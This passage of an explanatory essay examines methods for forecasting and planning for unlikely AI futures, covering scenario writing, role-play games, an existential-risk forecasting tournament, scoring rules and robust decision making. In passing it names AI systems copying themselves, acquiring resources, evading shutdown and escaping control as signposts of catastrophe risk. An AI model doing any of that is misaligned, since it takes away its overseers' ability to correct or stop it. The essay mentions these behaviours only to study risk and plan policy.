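The product is 0.4%. None of the numbers looks absurd, and writing them down lets readers argue with each one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited people to substitute their own numbers and predicted that they would struggle to get above 10%. Even if the first three conditions in the table were certain, the other seven would multiply to only about 10.4%.

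Those seven numbers are right only if they fully reflect the earlier successes, which is hard to achieve. If AI already learned faster than people and cost less than $25 an hour, investors would have an enormous incentive to pay for robots, chip factories and power stations, and the AI could help design them. If that made robots 90% likely and enough chips and power 85% likely, the probabilities of the last seven conditions would multiply to about 29% instead of 10.4%.

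A simpler example shows how large this mistake can be. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be easy or hard to build, and building it takes ten steps. Each step has a 99% chance of success if the technology is easy and a 61% chance if it is hard. On its own, each step therefore has an 80% chance, and someone who multiplies ten of these gets an 11% chance that all ten succeed. This is wrong because the steps all depend on whether the technology is easy or hard. The correct answer is the average of 0.99¹⁰ and 0.61¹⁰, which is about 46%. Each success is evidence that the technology is easy, so if the first nine steps succeed, the tenth has about a 98% chance, which is higher than people are often willing to write down.

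A chain also assumes that every step is necessary. If a result can happen in four independent ways, each with an 11% chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 37%. In the 2043 estimate, some conditions are necessary by definition, since AI can't do all physical work without robots or something like them. But someone worried about AI taking over research can drop the robot condition, and perhaps the $25 limit, because a company might pay far more than that for the world's best researcher.

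Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, which made his overall chance about 2%. Trump won the nomination. That alone doesn't prove the estimate was wrong, but whatever got Trump through the early stages was likely to help him in the later ones too.

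Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a long chain is therefore most reliable for one exact story, where every step is required. *AI 2027* is very unlikely to happen as written, with its theft, leaked memo and committee. The chance that AI surpasses people within a few years could still be high, because that could happen without any of those events.

### Rival stories

The best protection against one vivid story may be a second, equally vivid one. The AI Futures Project offered thousands of dollars in prizes for alternative scenarios. Lifland was disappointed because the submissions were less exciting than the team had hoped and few people built on the original scenario in depth.

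One entry, *A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025), describes AI that has very large effects but never becomes superintelligent. By spring 2027 the best models do most office work, but about 4% of people are still smarter than any of them, and each further gain takes far more computing power. American unemployment passes 10% in early 2028 and reaches 25% by the end of 2029, after humanoid robots arrive. The government pays every adult $1,000 a month. Nobody takes over the world, but humanity stops trying to do much. Most people spend their free time on a social network that generates videos and companions for them, and by 2035 hardly anyone has children.

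This fills a gap in *AI 2027*, where the economy hardly has time to react before superintelligence arrives. A minister could use it to plan for unemployment that lasts for years. But readers doubted some of its details too. One pointed out that groups who wanted children would have them and grow, so the population needn't collapse. It also predicts that AI research will resist automation until at least 2028. If METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace is roughly right, that prediction is already wrong. And it was written for the same contest, in the same style of dated entries and thinly disguised companies, so the two stories have similar starting points.

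*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) directly contradicts AI 2027 but doesn't tell a story of its own. It predicts that nothing particularly scary will have happened by the end of 2027 and that AI still won't be improving itself in any meaningful way. These predictions will be easy to check against events, but they are much less memorable than a stolen model and a leaked memo. Sceptics are at a disadvantage because it is hard to write an exciting story in which not much happens.

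In 2026 Kokotajlo's team published an alternative to *AI 2027*. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after a decade of safety research. Even in this slower future, the economy roughly doubles each year and only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Lifland describes the scenario as partly a recommendation, because the American government acts as the team hopes it would. The team had failed to write a believable long slowdown for *AI 2027*, so the new scenario depends on political choices that they had previously found hard to believe.

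### What role-play adds

A single author controls every character, so nobody in the story does anything the author hasn't thought of. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people can't list the things that would never occur to them, however hard they try. In a role-play exercise, the person playing China wants to win, regardless of how the story was supposed to go.

*Intelligence Rising*, a game that researchers began developing at Cambridge, gives teams the roles of governments and AI companies on the way to very powerful AI. The teams choose policies and research projects and negotiate with each other, while facilitators work out the consequences. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games over four years. Teams often fell into races, but they also often reached international agreements, which then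 came under strain. Cybersecurity was repeatedly important, and unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game. The evidence is mostly facilitators' observations, and there was no comparison group.

Some experimental evidence suggests that role-play can predict decisions. Kesten Green (2002) disguised six real conflicts, such as a pay dispute, and asked people to choose from a list what the parties had decided. People using their own judgement were right 28% of the time and game theorists 37%, while groups who acted out the conflicts reached the real decision 64% of the time. The players had to respond to each other's offers and refusals, an exchange that is hard to imagine alone. But Green supplied the possible outcomes. His conflicts were also between people with familiar motives, and nobody knows how well a player can act the part of a superintelligent AI.

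The rules of a game can also exclude futures. If the facilitator has decided that AI will surpass people within a few turns, no player can reach a future where AI progress levels off first. Organisers could start some games with a chip shortage or a long stall and keep a record of each one. The AI Futures Project lets others run its exercise, so people who disagree with AI 2027 could play it from different starting points. If teams of soldiers, trade unionists and Chinese officials made the same choices as AI researchers, that would be better evidence than another 25 games among people who already know the story.

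## Asking experts about unlikely AI futures

Expert elicitation is a structured way of getting probability judgements from specialists, who all answer the same carefully worded questions so that researchers can compare and combine the answers. Stories and role-play can show how an unlikely future might come about, but they don't give its probability. Elicitation works best on questions that events will soon settle. Unlikely futures are often distant, vague or new, and they can be left out when the organisers write the questions, score the answers or combine them.

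### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, finishing a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Of its 169 participants, 89 were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. The other 80 were superforecasters, generalists who had made unusually accurate forecasts, mostly about events no more than two years away.

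Participants first forecast alone. They then compared answers within their own group, debated in mixed teams of specialists and superforecasters, and finally read another team's arguments. The institute offered prizes for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Rewarding accuracy was harder, because anyone who correctly predicted human extinction would not be alive to receive a prize. For long-range questions, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting other forecasters' answers.

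| Outcome by 2100 | Median specialist | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Humanity goes extinct, from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Humanity goes extinct because of AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. People sometimes mistake the 6% and 1% for estimates of the risk from AI alone, as Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, did in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, at 4% against 2.13%. Even so, when the institute asked how to spend another $10,000 on reducing such risks, both groups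 gave AI the largest share.

Months of argument changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, point out that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence methodically. It makes more sense if they were looking for support for what they already thought, which is easier to do without being proved wrong when the answer is decades off. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme long-term forecasts but not extreme short-term ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

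The format may have been partly to blame. One participant, commenting on the institute's announcement, said they waited more than a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous teammates and forgot the details in the meantime. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The specialists also weren't a random sample of their fields. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

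The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, which was a better test of whether more discussion would help. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project and came to understand each other's arguments well, but their views hardly converged.

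### A gold medal in 2025

Participants in the tournament also forecast when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems did so in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

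A surprise like this doesn't prove that the forecast was bad, because an event with a 2.3% chance should happen about one time in 43. Events have so far settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. If each had carried an independent 2.3% chance of a surprise, the chance of at least one surprise would have been 59%.

Comparing the two groups is more informative. The specialists gave the outcome 3.7 times as much probability as the other group did, so someone who had thought the groups equally likely to understand AI progress better should now favour the specialists by 79% to 21%.

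Superforecasters also did worse on three AI benchmarks: MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. They assigned probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that AI reached, while specialists assigned 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. Multiplying the probabilities for all four results favours the specialists by about 65 to 1, but this assumes the results are independent. They probably have a common cause, since language models improved faster than most people expected, and that would make them much weaker evidence than four independent results.

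The climate questions are a further reason for caution. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only on AI. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

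None of this shows which group is right about extinction. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their views on long-term risks. A mathematics medal is evidence about how quickly AI is improving, but the argument about extinction also depends on whether people could control a very capable system and whether it could defeat them.

### Futures that don't fit a question

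Organisers can score a forecast only if someone can tell whether the event happened. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) explains that computer chess met this condition because chess programs have numerical ratings. In 1995, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extended the trend in these ratings and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997. General intelligence has no comparable scale. The paper adds that researchers had made little effort to forecast other forms of advanced AI (it cites Drexler's work) or to compare how likely they were.

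Patchwork AGI illustrates the difficulty. An organiser could ask an easily checked question, such as whether, by 2030, a group of agents will score 90% on a named test on which no single agent scores above 50%. But the scenario concerns a network that gradually becomes able to do everything people routinely do, perhaps before anyone notices. A group could pass the test while still far from general ability, and a network that had reached it might never take the test.

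Organisers can avoid this problem by appointing a judge. One of the tournament's questions for 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Specialists put the chance at 9% and superforecasters at 1%. Anyone will be able to check the answer, but the forecasters had to predict Bostrom's standards as well as the technology.

The choice of questions can also distort the answers. Citing earlier psychological research, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) note in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that people tend to ignore very unlikely events until asked about them, and then give them too much weight. A survey with ten questions about superintelligence and none about a blockade of Taiwan could therefore make superintelligence look too likely, while readers continued to ignore the blockade.

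### What scoring rewards

The most common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of a blockade next year is 1% and a forecaster answers 0.1%, the error raises their expected score by (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. Karger and colleagues use a version that doubles this to 0.000162.

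Someone who says 50% when the true chance is 60% loses 0.01, about 120 times as much as the forecaster who was wrong about the blockade. A planner could well care more about the blockade error, because that forecast was off by a factor of ten. But a forecaster who wants a good score should spend time on the question whose probability is near 50%.

Careless answers can even score better than accurate ones. If 100 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them happens. In that case, a forecaster who answered 0.1% every time would score better than one who correctly answered 1%. Something similar happened in the tournament. Individual specialists and superforecasters failed to beat a formula that predicted no change and another that extended current trends. The Forecasting Research Institute says these formulas did well partly because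 many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. They would look worse if a surprising event occurred.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend a logarithmic score instead, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Saying 0.1% when the truth is 1% lowers the expected score by 0.014, and saying 50% when the truth is 60% lowers it by 0.020. The penalty for the mistake about the blockade is now 70% of the penalty for the mistake near 50%, up from less than 1%. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity, and no later forecasts can make up for it.

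This gives people a reason to think carefully about small probabilities, but it doesn't give them better information. The careless forecaster in the example still wins whenever none of the 100 events happens. The proposal is based on mathematics, since Karger and colleagues were planning future tournaments, not reporting the results of one.

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting another team's median answer, so organisers can score them within days instead of waiting until 2100. Karger and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on shorter-term questions in which predicting other forecasters' answers was often as accurate as predicting the events directly. But the method is poorly suited to neglected futures. A forecaster who has good reasons to put the chance of a blockade at 20%, but expects the other team's median to be 0.1%, has an incentive to answer 0.1%.

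In the tournament, participants who accurately predicted others' estimates also gave lower estimates of every kind of risk. Skill at predicting other people may carry over to judging risk, or people near the middle of a group may find it easier to guess where the middle is. In the second case, their success is no evidence about the likelihood of extinction.

### When one expert disagrees with nine

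Suppose ten experts estimate the chance that a new kind of AI will appear by 2036. Nine say 0.1% and one says 20%. There are several standard ways to combine their answers:

- The median is 0.1%. It would be the same if the tenth expert had said 0.1% or 99%.
- The mean is 2.09%, about 21 times the median.
- The geometric mean of the odds is about 0.17%. To get it, an analyst turns each probability into odds, multiplies the ten numbers together, takes the tenth root and converts the result back.

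The right choice depends on why the tenth expert disagrees. If she works on the new design and has seen results the others haven't, even the mean may be too low. If she misread the question, the median is best. The geometric mean is less of a compromise than it looks, because a single very low estimate can distort it. If one of the other nine had carelessly written 0.0001%, the geometric mean would have fallen by half, to about 0.09%, while the mean would have barely changed.

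In the tournament, the median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. This shows that combining forecasts helps, but not that the median is better than the other two methods. The median is appealing mainly because it discards extreme answers, most of which are probably wrong. But researchers looking for less-explored futures have to examine those answers, because a future that most experts have never considered will first appear as a single unusual forecast.

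Publishing all ten answers would let readers see the disagreement. If all ten experts said 2%, the mean would be almost the same as for the panel with one dissenter, but a planner should respond differently. The unanimous experts would agree that the risk is small and real. When one expert dissents, someone should ask her what she knows.

A margin of error around the median doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. One reader of the institute's announcement was struck by how narrow the 95% intervals for total extinction risk were, with upper ends only two to five times the lower ends. Another reader explained that the intervals measured how precisely the study had located each group's median, not how unsure individual forecasters were. A group's median can be known precisely even when its members' forecasts differ by a factor of a thousand.

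### How wording changes a small probability

The institute also surveyed members of the public and found that their answers depended on the form of the question. The median estimate of the risk of human extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller, when they answered in odds. The two versions also used different examples of familiar probabilities, which may have caused some of the difference.

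An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, replying to comments on its announcement, expected the effect to be weaker among the tournament's participants because many specialists had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A weaker effect seems likely, but even one a thousand times weaker would change an answer by a factor of 750. The specialists may also have had a number in mind before they started. The background material on AI extinction listed seven earlier estimates, and four of them were 5%.

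Experts' forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who publish on AI. Their median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while their median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, say that full automation also requires employers to adopt the technology, which would explain some of the 69-year gap. But they report that different framings moved the estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stayed the same.

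Shifting a forecast's dates can greatly change the chance of an early arrival. Suppose a forecaster's probability that AGI has arrived starts at zero in 2026 and rises by one percentage point a year, reaching 15% by 2041. If rewording the question makes the whole forecast 12 years later, the chance of AGI by 2041 falls to 3%, and a planner who ignores anything below 5% will drop the scenario.

Asking for quantities instead of probabilities may help. For example, instead of asking how likely it is that more than a million AI chips will reach Europe next year, an organiser can ask for the number of chips that deliveries have only a 5% chance of falling below. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* compares the two formats on 36 questions and reports that people's accuracy was considerably more consistent from one question to the next when they gave quantities. The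 lowest probability in the experiment was 5%, but Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose extending the method to 1% and 0.1%, where people have much less experience to draw on.

Consistency checks can catch some errors. A forecaster might give 3% to a war in the next three years, and then 2% to a war in each of those years, which adds up to nearly 6%. Software can detect this inconsistency without waiting to see whether there is a war, but it can't determine which answer the forecaster should change.

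The institute made better ways of asking about small probabilities one of its research priorities. A comment on the plan, *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, describes measuring how reliably forecasters handle small numbers and trying other ways to ask, such as having them compare one risk with another. Comparison is promising because someone who can't tell 0.1% from 0.01% may still be able to say whether a blockade is more likely than a large earthquake in the same place. The institute's later account of the tournament's settled questions still listed better methods for low probabilities as future work, and Karger had said in 2024 that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

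### Conditional questions

Asking experts for conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one event given that another has happened, can bring out a future that a single forecast doesn't show. Suppose experts give AGI by 2036 a 50% chance if chip supplies continue and a 10% chance if a war cuts them off, and give such a war a 25% chance. The overall chance of AGI by 2036 is 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 10%, or 40%. Someone who saw only the 40% wouldn't know that the experts had considered a war, or how much they thought it would lower the chance of AGI.

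Superforecasters in the tournament more than quadrupled their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI when the institute asked them to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Their low overall estimate therefore depended partly on doubt that AGI would arrive by then. For anyone who expects AGI in the 2030s, the higher, conditional estimate is the better comparison.

A conditional tree joins several such questions. In an example from Karger and colleagues, forecasters first consider whether AI will score above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030. They then estimate the chance of world economic growth above 15% a year by 2045, putting it at 45% if AI passes the test and 10% if it doesn't. Finally, they estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 on each branch. Splitting the problem up keeps most of the answers in a range people can handle, since three steps of 10% each multiply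 to 0.1%. Multiplying a long chain of probabilities is also risky, as the 2043 estimate showed.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose a measure for choosing good questions, called the evidence ratio. It is the gap between the average forecasts on two branches, divided by how much forecasters typically disagree within a branch. If the forecasts of growth have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points on both branches, the programming question scores (45 − 10) ÷ 10 = 3.5. A question about whether the Red Sox will win baseball's World Series scores zero, because the result wouldn't change anyone's forecast of economic growth.

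A weakness of the ratio for this purpose is that it rises when forecasters agree, whether or not they are right. If everyone shared a mistaken theory, the standard deviation might fall to 5 points and the ratio would double to 7. A question that mattered only to one unusual expert would score badly. The ratio also leaves out how likely the first event is. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise everyone's estimate of the risk of nuclear extinction, but Karger and colleagues note that such an unlikely event makes a poor question.

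The institute's project with 22 participants is the best available test of conditional questions about AI. The participants looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would most change their minds, but they expected even the best question to narrow the 25-point gap between the two groups by only about one percentage point.

For example, the sceptics said they would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if METR or a similar body concluded that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. But they saw only a 1% chance of this happening by 2030, so they expected their estimate to move by less than 0.02 percentage points on average.

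Conditional questions showed more clearly what the groups disagreed about. The worried group gave an 88% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the sceptics gave 90%. Over the next 1,000 years, the worried group gave a 40% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI, and the sceptics gave 30%. These outcomes included disasters that killed half of humanity, which the original question didn't count, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, much of the 250-fold disagreement about this century seems to have been about timing. A planner who read only the sceptics' 0.1% would have missed that they regarded AI as seriously dangerous in the long run.

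Sarma and colleagues also want experts to be asked conditional questions about policy. Knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening is little help to a minister who needs to know whether a treaty or an investment would change that probability. Answers to conditional questions are harder to check, because nobody can see what would have happened if the government had chosen differently.

### Probabilities for whole scenarios

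The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same specialists repeatedly. It gives them short descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asks what share of the panel will later say each one best matches what happened. Forecasts about a broad scenario can then be checked against the panel's later choices, without reducing the scenario to a test score.

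The answers give expected shares of votes, which are not the probabilities of the scenarios. Suppose a panel member thinks there is an 80% chance that a tenth of the panel will choose rapid progress and a 20% chance that nine-tenths will. The expected share is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 26%, but the chance that most of the panel chooses rapid progress is 20%. Nobody can check these forecasts until the panel votes. The three descriptions also differ mainly in speed, so a chip shortage and an agreed pause would both count as slow progress, even though governments would need to respond to them differently.

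Researchers could also derive scenarios from forecasts. They could ask a hundred experts about chip supplies, treaties, robots and the number of AI companies, then group those whose answers were similar. Each group would represent developments that some experts expect together. Kilian's groups, by contrast, could contain conditions that nobody expected to occur together.

In the tournament, participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear war. Grouping them might produce a set of pessimists and a set of optimists who differed little in how they thought the future would unfold. An expert with an unusual combination of views would also not form a group, so her views would be lost, as they are in a median. The method is therefore better suited to describing existing schools of thought than to finding a future that nobody has described.

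In a 2020 Foreign Affairs article, Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who led the research that identified superforecasters, proposed starting with scenarios and attaching checkable questions to them. Scenario writers would imagine several distant futures. Forecasters would then estimate the chances of nearer events that should happen if the world were heading towards one of those futures, and planners would watch how the estimates changed.

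Suppose a planner gives a 10% chance to a pause in AI development. She picks a signpost, such as both governments agreeing to count each other's training chips. The signpost has a 60% chance of appearing by 2029 if a pause is coming and a 10% chance if it isn't. If the signpost appears, the chance of a pause rises to 40%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to about 5%.

Several signposts are more useful than one only if they are fairly independent. Seeing three independent signposts of this strength would raise the chance to 96%. If all three were different reports of the same negotiations, the chance would stay at 40%. Karger and colleagues describe a 2015 exercise in which experts picked three early signs that AI was about to disrupt office work. The organisers asked for signs closely related to the outcome but not to each other.

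Scoblic and Tetlock's proposal would help most with less-explored futures, because forecasters could estimate the probability of a scenario's early stages even when the scenario itself is too vague or distant to score. The evidence so far is much less encouraging. The institute's 22 participants searched hard for early events that would change their views and found none that would change them much. Karger and his co-authors also hoped that accuracy on early questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but the tournament's first 38 results didn't show this. Forecasters who predicted early events well might still be able to tell a government that a pause was becoming more likely, even if they couldn't say what it would lead to.

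## Making plans that allow for unlikely futures

Even after a government learns that a pause in AI development is becoming more likely, it has to decide how much to spend preparing for one. In a 2026 RAND report on AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues offer advice on such decisions. They want officials to spend less time debating when AGI will arrive and more time preparing for a range of AI futures. Language models drafted most of the report's text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.

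### Planning without an agreed probability

Sarma and colleagues compare AGI with a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001. Defence planners work out responses to such events without first agreeing on how likely they are. They choose cases that are plausible, would have serious consequences and lack adequate preparation. A forecast helps them find these cases. If one official gives AGI by 2030 a 10% chance and another gives it 40%, both can accept that the government needs a plan for it, though they may disagree about how much to spend on the plan.

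*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) argues that national security leaders rarely get to choose their crises. The September 11 attacks reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce America's commitments abroad. Revolutions in the Arab world drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope of a stable relationship with Moscow. Officials could have foreseen many of the forces behind these events, but mostly failed to plan for the most difficult forms they might take.

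The argument is more moderate than its title, since Chorev and Predd also call for humility about where AI is heading. But they chose their three examples because the events happened. A fair test would also count the crises that never came despite governments preparing for them at great expense. "The worst" is also hard to define, because someone can always imagine something worse. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, criticise security planners who rely on worst cases and fictional scenarios and stop asking how probable they are. In a 2026 Foreign Affairs article, summarised by Observatorio Global UDLAP, Sullivan and Feldman suggest a compromise in which policymakers keep a base case and test their policies against more dangerous alternatives.

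### Triggers for thinking again

Sarma and colleagues would use different evidence to decide when to introduce different policies. Security measures should respond to what AI can demonstrably do, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern before anyone sells it. Help for workers can wait until AI visibly affects jobs, but governments need years to pass the laws and build the programmes that deliver it. Support for research should continue whatever officials believe about AGI's arrival.

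They also propose triggers, which are events that should lead planners to reconsider their assumptions. For example, officials who had assumed AGI was far away would have to revise that view if AI completed several-week software projects without help or substantially automated more than half of AI research.

The software trigger may be close. A two-week project takes about 80 working hours, five times the 16 hours that METR reported in May. If the length of task AI can handle doubles every three or seven months, as in the British scenarios, it would reach 80 hours in December 2026 or September 2027. METR can't yet measure such long tasks reliably, so it may be impossible to tell when that happens. Before changing a policy, an official might also reasonably want AI to succeed more than half the time.

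Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires" that would automatically trigger a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and other tests that were supposed to stay hard for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. Thresholds are difficult to define in advance, and the right response depends on circumstances. Their advice is sensible, but an agency that has promised only to reassess its policy can do so without changing anything. It could reduce that risk by deciding beforehand who must act when the trigger is met, and by what date, while leaving the response open.

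### The missing stall

RAND's analysis largely assumes that investment and technical progress will continue, though perhaps at varying speeds. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation could cause long stagnation, a scenario they say they don't develop in detail. Both of their concrete triggers would show that AGI was closer than expected. They also suggest watching whether more computing power still makes AI more capable, which could reveal a stall, but they don't name a level at which planners should reconsider.

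This omission affects their advice to keep investing in computing infrastructure regardless of when AGI arrives. They report that plans for demanding scenarios often work well in easier ones, but a stall isn't just a milder version of rapid progress. A government that expects rapid progress might pay for power stations and data centres that would stand partly idle if progress stopped. The advice is therefore safer if AGI is merely late than if AI stops improving.

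In March 2025, about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a Canadian planning exercise that considered five scenarios for 2030, including a stall in AI progress. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota call a stall unlikely but suggest responses to it, including wider use of existing AI and stronger cyber defences. They expect that even if AI did not advance beyond its 2026 level, it would transform the economy as businesses learned to use it.

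Three of the five Canadian scenarios involve superintelligence, and the suggested response to all three is international cooperation. Counting how many scenarios support each response is as misleading here as it was with the British set. If the organisers had described three scenarios in which AI progress stalls and only one with superintelligence, wider use of existing AI might have been the most common suggestion.

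### Robust decision making

Robust decision making is a method for choosing a plan when people can't agree on probabilities. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) proposes it for futures that are hard to predict. Analysts start with a plan and run a computer model thousands or even millions of times to learn when the plan fails. This differs from the common approach of using a model to describe the best estimate of the future, then choosing the plan that suits it.

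The health ministry that had to decide how many radiologists to train could use a very small version:

1. **Propose a plan.** The ministry aims to have 1,000 radiologists in ten years, each able to read 10,000 scans a year.
2. **Run it through many futures.** The analysts assume 10, 15 or 20 million scans a year, and suppose that AI does 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the reading. This gives 15 futures.
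3. **Find where it fails.** The ministry has too few radiologists in 5 of the 15. In four of those five, there are at least 15 million scans and AI does no more than 20% of the reading.
4. **Revise it.** The ministry arranges to retrain up to 600 other doctors if waiting lists start to grow. The new plan fails in only one future, in which there are 20 million scans and AI reads none of them.

The analysts then test the revised plan in the same way, and stop when the ministry can accept the remaining failures. The result depends on what counts as a failure. If the ministry also wanted to avoid having more than twice as many radiologists as it needed, the original plan would fail in four more futures.

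Specialists call the third step scenario discovery. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) describes it as a search for combinations of uncertain conditions that are strongly correlated with failure. The description should cover most of the futures in which the plan fails and few of those in which it works. In the example, changing "no more than 20%" to "no more than 40%" would cover all five failures but also include one future in which the plan works.

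Wack's team at Shell wrote scenarios and then asked what they meant for the business. Robust decision making tests the plan first and draws the scenarios from the results. A neglected future can therefore get attention because it would ruin the plan, even if nobody thought it likely or interesting beforehand. Planners also consider probabilities after the test. The ministry only needs to judge whether heavy demand and little help from AI are likely enough to occur together to justify the retraining scheme, rather than forecast all 15 futures.

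Planners have used the method on large public projects. In 2012 RAND researchers David Groves and Jordan Fischbach helped the US Bureau of Reclamation study the next 50 years of the Colorado River basin, according to Scientia (2018). Lempert describes a similar test of Sacramento's 2016 regional transport plan, which had to improve mobility while meeting strict limits on greenhouse gases.

However, a model can vary only the factors that someone has put into it. The ministry's 15 futures don't include a cyberattack that shuts down the hospitals' AI for a month, and running a million versions of the same model wouldn't reveal one. Robust decision making is good at finding dangerous combinations of known uncertainties, but planners still need open lists, role-play and outsiders to find uncertainties they have missed.

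### The method applied to AI policy

*Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) appears to be the only full application of robust decision making to AI policy published so far. It examines how a government could keep the economy growing without letting inequality rise too much. Its model distinguishes between horizontal automation, in which machines take over work that people do, and vertical automation, which improves processes that machines already perform. For example, a program that takes over reading a type of scan from radiologists is horizontal automation, while a better version of a program that already reads chest X-rays is vertical.

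Sytsma tested 81 combinations of incentives and disincentives for the two kinds of automation across thousands of simulated futures, which varied in how fast automation spreads, how much it raises productivity and how much tasks depend on each other. He measured each combination's effects on income and inequality, its regret (how much worse it does in a given future than the best policy for that future) and its robustness (the share of futures in which it achieves the desired result).

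All of the best-performing packages strongly encouraged vertical automation, whatever the government's goal. Many packages could produce moderate growth. Far fewer could produce growth fast enough to change which countries lead the world economy, and those needed more specific technological conditions. Whether to also encourage horizontal automation depended mainly on how hard it is to automate new tasks and how quickly automation spreads on its own. For a government that wants to keep growth at its historical rate and limit inequality, Sytsma suggests strong support for vertical automation and moderate limits on horizontal automation.

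The finding that one policy works under so many assumptions is useful, but tax officials would have to tell the two kinds of automation apart, and Sytsma calls for better ways to measure them. His thousands of futures differ only in their economics, and the factors he varied don't directly represent a blockade of Taiwan, a verified pause or an AI system that escapes control. A policy that succeeds in 90% of the simulations has a 90% chance of success only if all the simulations are equally likely.

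Other researchers have the same aim but use only part of the method. Carnegie Endowment (2026) looked for indicators and policies that would be useful whichever of three rival views of AI and work turned out to be right. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* describes a workshop whose participants imagine a slow and a fast 2030, then work back to what they should start doing in 2026. Such exercises take less work than building a model and can include things that are hard to measure. However, a plan that works in two scenarios could still fail in a future between them or unlike either.

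### When preparation pays

Suppose a government can spend £2 billion now on a preparation that would cut its loss in one unlikely future from £100 billion to £20 billion. If the chance of that future is p, the government's expected loss, in billions of pounds, is 2 + 20p if it prepares and 100p if it doesn't. The two are equal when 80p = 2, so preparing saves money on average if p is above 2.5%.

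The regret of each choice is the difference between what it costs and what the better choice would have cost:

| | The unlikely future happens | It doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost if the government prepares | 22 | 2 |
| Total cost if it doesn't prepare | 100 | 0 |
| Regret of preparing | 0 | 2 |
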